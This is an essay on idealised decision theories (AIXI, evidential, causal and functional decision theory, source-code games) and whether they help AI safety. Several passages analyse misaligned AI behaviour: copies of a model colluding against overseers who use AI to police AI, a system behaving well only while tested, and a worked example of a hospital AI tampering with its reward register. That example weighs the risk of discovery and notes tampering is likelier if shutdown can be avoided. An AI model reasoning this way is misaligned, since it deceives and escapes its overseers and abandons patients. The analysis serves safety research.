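People rarely meet exact copies of themselves or anyone who can predict them almost perfectly. MacDermott and colleagues expect AI systems to face such situations more often, because others can copy or inspect their code or weights, the numbers that training adjusts. They warn that this could undermine safety proposals in which AI systems police one another. Those proposals assume that the systems won't cooperate against their overseers, but systems that could link their decisions might. Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative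 and uncooperative institution designs*, call for research on how programs that read each other's code behave, whether or not their designers chose them well.

Language models can already take part in these games by writing the programs. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, tested how well leading models could predict and classify such programs, and had models submit programs in repeated two-player games and in simulated evolution. Some programs cooperated, some maximised their own payoff, and some were deceptive. The players could read each other's programs, which is much easier than predicting a neural network's behaviour from its weights. Cooper and colleagues suggest that a prompt could also serve as the program, with a language model interpreting it.

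Training may influence which decision theory a system follows, and Bell and colleagues studied this question for reinforcement learning in 2021. A made-up example shows how much can depend on what the learner compares. An agent plays Newcomb's problem repeatedly against a predictor that can read its policy but can't foresee individual choices. The agent's policy takes one box with 90% probability for the first 1,000 rounds and 10% for the next 1,000, and the predictor fills the opaque box with the same probability in each round.

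| Average winnings | Took one box | Took both |
|---|---|---|
| First 1,000 rounds | $900,000 | $901,000 |
| Next 1,000 rounds | $100,000 | $101,000 |
| All rounds together | $820,000 | $181,000 |

This is Simpson's paradox again, with the agent's policy as the confounder. A learner that compares the two actions under its current policy will find that taking both boxes always pays $1,000 more. It will gradually take both boxes more often, until the opaque box is always empty and it wins only $1,000 a round. A learner that compares the two periods will see that it averaged $900,100 a round in the first and $100,900 in the second, and will move towards taking one box. Adjusting for the confounder gave the right answer in the hospital because the agent couldn't change how ill the patients were, but here the confounder is the agent's own policy, which it can change.

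Developers also run many copies of the same language model at once. The copies share weights but may choose differently, because they usually have different prompts and language models normally choose their words partly at random. Suppose two copies with identical prompts play the prisoner's dilemma. The model cooperates with probability 0.9 or 0.1, and each copy assigns equal probability to the two values. A copy's own choice is evidence about which value is correct, so the chance that the other copy cooperates is 82% if it cooperates and 18% if it defects. EDT therefore gives cooperating an expected payoff of 1.64 and defecting 1.36.

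If the copy knew that the probability was 0.9, it would learn nothing about the other copy from its own choice. EDT would then expect 1.8 from cooperating and 2.8 from defecting, so it would defect. As in the tickle defence, an agent that knows itself better gets less evidence from its own acts. FDT would treat the probability itself as its choice. If both copies cooperate with probability p, each gets an average of 1 + p, so they should always cooperate.

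Models that share weights also can't necessarily predict each other. Even with full access to its own weights, a model may be unable to prove anything about what a copy will do. It could run the copy, but only if it had the copy's prompt and enough computing time, and it would need the same random numbers to be sure of the same output. A program that doesn't share the model's weights might still predict it quite well if trained on the model's past choices.

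Records of what earlier copies of a model did are also observational data. A model that uses them to predict the effects of its own actions has a better reference class than the agent with the doctors' files, because the earlier decisions came from the same weights. But the records are confounded, like the doctors' files, if they leave out something in the copies' prompts that affected both their actions and the outcomes.

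## Whether idealised theories are too remote to be useful

Shpitser needed only a sentence to call discussion of AIXI and source-code-aware agents sterile. Spelled out, the complaint is an argument:

1. A theory of decision earns its place by helping with decisions that someone faces.
2. No computer can run AIXI, and hardly anyone has to deal with an opponent that has read their source code.
3. The methods that do settle real decisions, such as the g-formula, owe nothing to either theory.
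4. Work on these theories is therefore idle.

He also offered the analogy that fluid dynamics could be written in the language of set theory, but that wouldn't make it part of set theory, and anyone who wants to understand fluids has to pick a more suitable level of abstraction.

The analogy fits what AIXI did with the HIV records. AIXI could represent the problem, but its choice between the two stories about the doctors depended on the lengths of computer programs. This could not reveal how the doctors had chosen, and anyone who already knew would gain nothing by restating that knowledge as a program. But people who work on idealised agents are mostly trying to answer other questions, and they have replies to each premise.

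### Stating the right answer before approximating it

In *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, Soares and Fallenstein (2015) don't think that good test results would be enough to trust an AI system more capable than people. Their example is an algorithm, described by Jon Bird and Paul Layzell in 2002, that evolved circuits to produce an oscillating signal. In a simulation it would have evolved an oscillator, but on real hardware it turned the tracks of its circuit board into a makeshift radio. The radio picked up signals from nearby computers, so tests in that room would have found nothing wrong with it.

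Soares and Fallenstein argue that designers must understand why a system's way of deciding is a good one before they can expect it to decide well in situations that nobody has tested or imagined. That requires a definition of the best decision. It doesn't matter if no computer could carry out the definition, because it serves as the standard that practical methods are supposed to approximate.

In *Embedded Agency*, Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant add a mathematical reason to doubt testing. Suppose a program should print only 1s, a single 0 would be a catastrophe, and nobody can understand the code, so the only check is to run it and watch. Some programs print 1s for a while and then a 0, and the longest wait before the 0 grows faster with the program's length than any computable function. So no computable formula gives a long enough testing time for programs of every length. This is a worst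 case, and most faulty programs fail much sooner. Demski and Garrabrant worry about the exception, a system that recognises when people are testing it and behaves well until they stop.

In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant worry that developers will misunderstand the systems they build because the usual concepts of agency come from theories like AIXI, in which the agent stands outside its world. They reject the idea that each theoretical problem must correspond to a practical failure. They don't expect anyone to write an AI system in formal logic, or an AI system to cause an accident by being "bad at counterfactuals". They compare their work to science rather than engineering and say they approach it as an intellectual puzzle. *Safety engineering, target selection, and alignment theory* had earlier made a similar point about theories of logical uncertainty.

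The best-known defence of idealised theories is *The Rocket Alignment Problem*, a fictional dialogue by Eliezer Yudkowsky. It is on the website of MIRI, the institute where Soares, Fallenstein, Demski and Garrabrant also did their work. The dialogue is set in a world that has aeroplanes but not Newton's laws or calculus. One character wants to know how to fire an ideal cannonball so that it circles a perfectly round, airless Earth forever. A sceptic objects that nobody will reach the Moon by cannon. The first character agrees, but replies that people who can't solve even this problem are not close to landing on the Moon.

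The physics her world lacks gives a speed of about 7.9 kilometres per second. In its first second at that speed, the ball falls about five metres while the ground curves away by the same distance. No ordinary cannon can fire that fast, but satellites in low orbit travel at roughly that speed, so solving the unrealistic problem has a practical use.

The example shows that a remote ideal can be useful, but not that decision theory resembles celestial mechanics. A short set of equations describes orbits, but whether such equations exist for agents is the point in dispute. Yudkowsky's character admits that nobody can tell in advance which questions will matter. *Embedded Agency* concedes in a footnote that evolution produced human brains by brute force, with no understanding of these questions. A designer therefore doesn't need the ideal to build a capable agent, so the defence rests on the claim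 that people need the ideal to know when to trust such an agent.

### How rare the difficult cases are

Soares and Fallenstein respond to the objection that nobody meets an exact copy of themselves by arguing that the copy need not be exact. Suppose the payoffs are those from the previous section, and an opponent in the prisoner's dilemma makes the same choice as the agent 90% of the time. The agent expects 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 0 = 1.8 conditional on cooperating, and 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 3 = 1.2 conditional on defecting. They give the realistic example of an AI system dealing with its programmers, who know its workings well enough to predict it with 90% accuracy.

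How common such cases are depends on the payoffs. Cooperation has the higher conditional expectation here only if the two choices match more than 75% of the time, whereas one-boxing in Newcomb's problem has it if the predictor is right more than 50.05% of the time. The choices of ordinary acquaintances may often match more than 50.05% of the time but seldom more than 75%. A causal theorist would defect however often the choices match.

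Soares and Fallenstein argue that a CDT agent would make only some of the improvements its decision theory needs, even if the theory cost it money, so there is reason not to leave all this to the AI system. If the agent expects someone to copy it and set it against the copy, it will rewrite itself to cooperate, because the copy will inherit the change. It won't do so if the copy already exists, because rewriting itself can no longer affect the copy.

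They illustrate the danger with a blackmailer who has an early version of a trading agent's source code. He can release a virus that will cost each of them at least $150 million unless the agent pays him $100 million. He will release it only if he is confident that the agent would pay, which he predicts by working out what the early version would do. Before he decides, the agent may rewrite itself to refuse. If the early version would reason the same way, an agent that rewrites itself never faces the virus. But a CDT agent treats the early version's behaviour as beyond its influence. If it is certain that the blackmail will come, it expects refusing to cost $50 million more than paying, so it would give up as much as $49 million to avoid the rewrite.

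The story assumes a blackmailer who can predict the agent almost perfectly, so it is weak evidence about how often such losses would occur. It does undermine the assumption that a more capable agent would remove every flaw in its decision theory, because keeping the flaw is the better choice by the standard the agent uses at the time.

Soares and Fallenstein accept that their own proposed ideal is uncomputable, since it would need an oracle to determine which statements have proofs, but they consider this forgivable in a definition. So although the second premise is true of AIXI, it counts against using AIXI as a method, not against using it to define a goal.

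### What practical methods owe to decision theory

Soares and Fallenstein write that statisticians already use CDT "under the guise of 'potential outcomes'", and that economists, game theorists and builders of narrow AI systems use it too. The g-formula and CDT do both evaluate an action as an intervention, but this doesn't show that statisticians took the idea from CDT. The paper Soares and Fallenstein cite for potential outcomes in statistics is by Donald Rubin and dates from 1974, four years before Gibbard and Harper published their version of CDT.

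Examples of decision theory borrowing from causal inference are easier to find. Everitt, Leike and Hutter used Pearl's do-operator to define CDT for sequences of decisions, and MacDermott and colleagues used causal graphs to compare CDT with rival theories. None of the methods that corrected the zidovudine estimates used a universal prior or a program that reads another program's code. The third premise is therefore correct so far for AIXI and source-code theories.

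Idealised theories could still be useful, because some of them concern systems that don't exist yet. How much to expect from them depends on whether there is a general theory of agents to find.

### Realism about rationality

According to *Something like realism about rationality*, a wiki page on this dispute, the AI researcher Richard Ngo introduced the phrase "realism about rationality" in September 2018. He was criticising a mindset in which intelligence is "more like momentum than like fitness". A body's momentum is its mass times its velocity. Evolutionary fitness is as central to biology as momentum is to physics, but no short formula gives an organism's fitness, because it depends on the details of its body, genes and surroundings.

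If intelligence is like fitness, a theory of the ideal agent could be correct and still reveal little about real agents. Ngo didn't count AIXI among the simple and powerful frameworks he was questioning, for the same reason he wouldn't call physics a simple description of biology. Shpitser makes a similar point about fluids and sets.

One reader answered with a story about two groups of early astronomers. The first group insists that planets follow a simple rule and guesses that they move in circles, while the second thinks the world is too complicated for simple rules. The first group is wrong about circles, but its successors discover the correct rule. Ngo replied that the outcome would be different if the groups were studying what makes people happy or companies succeed, because people make progress in those fields by trying things, and elegant equations there tend to rest on unjustified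 simplifications.

Ngo later came to endorse something close to the view he had criticised. In *Richard Ngo's Shortform*, he describes the principles of agency as "scale-free", meaning that evidence from economics, sociology and politics can improve technical work on AI alignment, and vice versa. This supports AIXI less than it may appear to, because someone who looks for principles of agency in firms and governments draws on a great deal of observation and may find principles that resemble neither AIXI nor FairBot.

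A separate doubt is that developers train AI systems rather than writing a decision theory into them. A trained system might follow EDT in one setting and CDT in another, or some rule that no philosopher has named. Soares has written that the first artificial minds will by default be a mess of interconnected kludges with no clearly separate goal. He can consistently believe this and still use an idealised theory as a standard for judging such systems, but the theory is then a poor description of what they will do.

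### Research without experiments

In *Agent foundations*, Altair (2025) defends studying agents mathematically, without experiments. The powerful agents that concern him don't exist, and he thinks current models don't show the behaviour he wants to understand. He compares his work to Alan Turing's theory of computation. Turing didn't need experiments to write his 1936 paper, and people invented programming languages capable of any computation before they built computers with the same capability.

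In a long reply under the post, a critic objects that Turing is a selected example, since most elegant mathematics never finds a practical use and computation may be unusual in having such a neat theory. The critic also argues that there are already agents to experiment on. People are agents, at least in some respects, and current AI systems are cheap to study. If a theory of agency implies nothing about either, there is little reason to trust it about more powerful systems.

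Another participant listed successes that began with thought experiments or mathematics, including Galileo's relativity and Einstein's. The critic answered that experiments later showed which of those ideas to keep. The critic seems right, but researchers can still start from theory as long as they test it at some stage. Altair told a different commenter that he was trying to build a theory that makes testable predictions about current and near-future systems. That goal sets a clearer standard for his work than the post does. *Agent foundations paradigmatizing in math and science*, a sympathetic response from November 2025, remarks that the discussion didn't settle what kind of subject agent foundations is.

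People who have done this research also disagree about its priority. *My research agenda in agent foundations* says that one more person would do more good by helping to slow AI development than by joining the field, but that the writer's own talents lie in theory. Yudkowsky and Soares have stopped their alignment research because they felt it had failed and knew of no new direction promising enough to pursue. Their judgement is significant because they had defended the approach for years, but they were judging it by whether it solved alignment, and a theory could fall far short of that and still be useful. Others have continued the work, including in recent papers on embedded versions of AIXI.

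### Four uses of an ideal

An idealised theory can be useful in at least four ways. It can specify what a system should do, supply algorithms, predict how real systems will behave, or expose errors in a design. A theory can succeed at one of these without succeeding at the others, and defenders and critics of AIXI often have different uses in mind.

Soares and Fallenstein want a specification. *Safety engineering, target selection, and alignment theory* suggests a benchmark for one: being able to program a computer to reliably pursue a simple goal, such as making as much diamond as possible. AIXI doesn't meet this benchmark, because it maximises a number it receives with its observations, and nothing in its formula represents diamonds. Even as a specification of how to maximise that number, it depends on the choice of universal machine, which can make AIXI follow any policy.

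Soares and Fallenstein examine a source-code version of updateless decision theory that works by proof. It considers the possible outcomes from best to worst and adopts the first policy it can prove leads to one of them. They also report a game in which it fails. Two players each write down a number from 0 to 10, and each receives the number of dollars they wrote if the total is no more than 10. A person who knows the agent can predict her writes 9. The agent foresees this and writes 1, so its greater predictive power leaves it with less money than she gets.

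The method can also fail when used to evaluate a simple program. Suppose a program always picks the worst of three policies. Because it provably never picks the middle one, the method can prove anything about what would happen if the program did, as in the choice between $5 and $10, and may therefore recommend the middle policy. The field has made precise the problem of specifying what would happen if a fixed algorithm gave a different output, but Soares and Fallenstein conclude that no satisfactory account yet exists.

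Idealised theories have led to some algorithms, but none is a standard tool for choosing a treatment. AIXI inspired a program that could learn simple tasks. The study of agents that can read each other's source code produced programs that cooperate by proof or simulation, and games that language models can play.

Idealised theories have been more useful for exposing errors. Wyeth and Hutter turned long-standing informal complaints about AIXI into definitions and proofs, which showed where attempted repairs still fall short. Soares and Fallenstein describe an error in evidential reasoning that is more like the hospital example than it first appears. An agent almost always takes the worse of two actions, and takes the better one only when cosmic rays have damaged its circuits. Suppose the better action is worth 10, the worse one is worth 6, and the damage subtracts 7. Conditional on taking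 the better action, the agent expects 10 − 7 = 3, which is less than 6, so it takes the worse one.

The better action looks bad because of what usually leads the agent to take it, just as HAART looked bad because of what led doctors to prescribe it. A defender of EDT can reply that an agent that knows its circuits are sound has no reason to avoid the better action. But an agent that can't check its circuits will keep choosing the worse one, and its records will keep showing the same correlation. *Embedded Agency* describes the general pattern, in which an agent avoids an action it wrongly expects to turn out badly and so may never get the feedback that would correct the belief.

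### An agent that alters its own reward

AIXI's most important prediction is about how a capable agent would treat its source of reward. Suppose an AI system chooses treatments for a hospital, and its daily reward is the share of patients the hospital's register records as surviving. Its reward is about 0.7 a day. It could instead use one day to alter the register so that every patient is always recorded as surviving.

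The system's reward may depend on the patients or on the register. Because the register has always been accurate, no amount of past data favours either hypothesis. The system is in the same position as the agent with two stories about the HIV doctors, except that it can run an experiment by tampering with the register. If the reward depends on the patients, tampering earns nothing that day and changes nothing afterwards. If it depends on the register, the system will earn 1 that day and every day after.

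Let p be the probability that the system gives to the register hypothesis, and m the number of days it has left. Tampering has the higher expected reward if

p × 0.3m > (1 − p) × 0.7

| Probability of the register hypothesis | Days left for tampering to be worthwhile |
|---|---|
| 10% | More than 21 |
| 1% | More than 231 |
| 0.1% | More than 2,331 |

A system that plans far enough ahead will therefore run the test even if it assigns the register hypothesis a low probability. The hypothesis is true, because the computer that issues the reward reads the register, so after the test the system has no further reason to treat anyone.

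Michael Cohen, Hutter and Michael Osborne argued in 2022 that sufficiently advanced agents would intervene in their own reward. In the hospital example, such an argument holds only if the agent thinks of the register hypothesis, gives it a non-negligible probability, plans for reward over a long period, and can alter the register with little effort.

The risk of discovery can also stop a system from tampering. Suppose people who discovered the tampering would switch the system off, so that it earned no more reward. If the system gives the register hypothesis a probability of 1%, a 0.5% chance of discovery is enough to deter it, however many days it has left. The prediction that a system will tamper is therefore much stronger if the system can avoid discovery, or prevent people from switching it off, than if it can't.

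A less remote theory supports part of the same conclusion. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) analyses such cases with causal influence diagrams, which don't require a universal prior. In the hospital case, a path runs from the system's decision through the register to its reward, which is enough to show that an incentive to tamper is possible. The paper also describes related cases, such as an agent that rewrites the program that calculates its reward, or influences the human feedback developers use to train that program. It argues that since people can see how these tricks would raise the reward, a sufficiently advanced learning system could discover this too.

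AIXI adds an account of how an agent could come to suspect that the path exists and when finding out would be worthwhile. It doesn't provide the probability that the table depends on, which comes from the prior. Under some priors, AIXI would never touch the register.

A more basic objection is that training a system with rewards need not produce a system that wants rewards. *Embedded Agency* gives the example of evolution, which selected for reproductive fitness but produced organisms that want many other things. Similarly, the hospital's system might come to care about patients, or about some habit that happened to go with high rewards in training, and not about the register.

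The evidence from rats and people fits both sides. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* cites a 1954 experiment in which James Olds and Peter Milner placed electrodes in the pleasure centres of rats' brains, and compares this with people's use of drugs that act directly on pleasure. But many people who know the effects of such drugs refuse them. The prediction about reward therefore applies only to a system that chooses its actions for the sake of future reward, and the theory of AIXI can't show which training methods produce such a system.

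### The idealisations of causal inference

Shpitser's own field also relies on idealisations. In his HIV example, he assumes that the agent has the true causal graph and infinitely many records, and no hospital has either. If idealisation alone made a theory useless, his example would be useless too.

Causal inference has served the same four uses well. The g-formula specifies which quantity an agent should compare. Inverse-probability weighting is an algorithm that epidemiologists can run on real data. The theory predicted that ordinary adjustment for CD4 counts would give a misleading answer, and it exposed the null paradox, an error in the obvious way of applying the g-formula.

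Idealised causal inference succeeds because researchers can relax its assumptions one at a time and estimate how much each one affects the result. The theory assumes unlimited data, but the zidovudine study had only 2,178 men, so it estimated the drug's effect as a range. The vasopressin researchers calculated how strong a confounder missing from the records would have to be to explain their result. A randomised trial can then check some of the conclusions without relying on the same causal graph.

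Relying on the ideal is still risky. In the constructed HIV example, a single arrow missing from the causal graph reversed the g-formula's advice. But the analyst knew which assumption to doubt and could have asked the doctors about it.

Nobody can ask a comparable question about AIXI's prior, because there is no agreement on which universal machine is right. Theories of source-code-aware agents have come somewhat closer to practice. Critch's limited proofs and Oesterheld's simulations both avoid FairBot's endless search, and the payoff lost by using simulations is easy to calculate.
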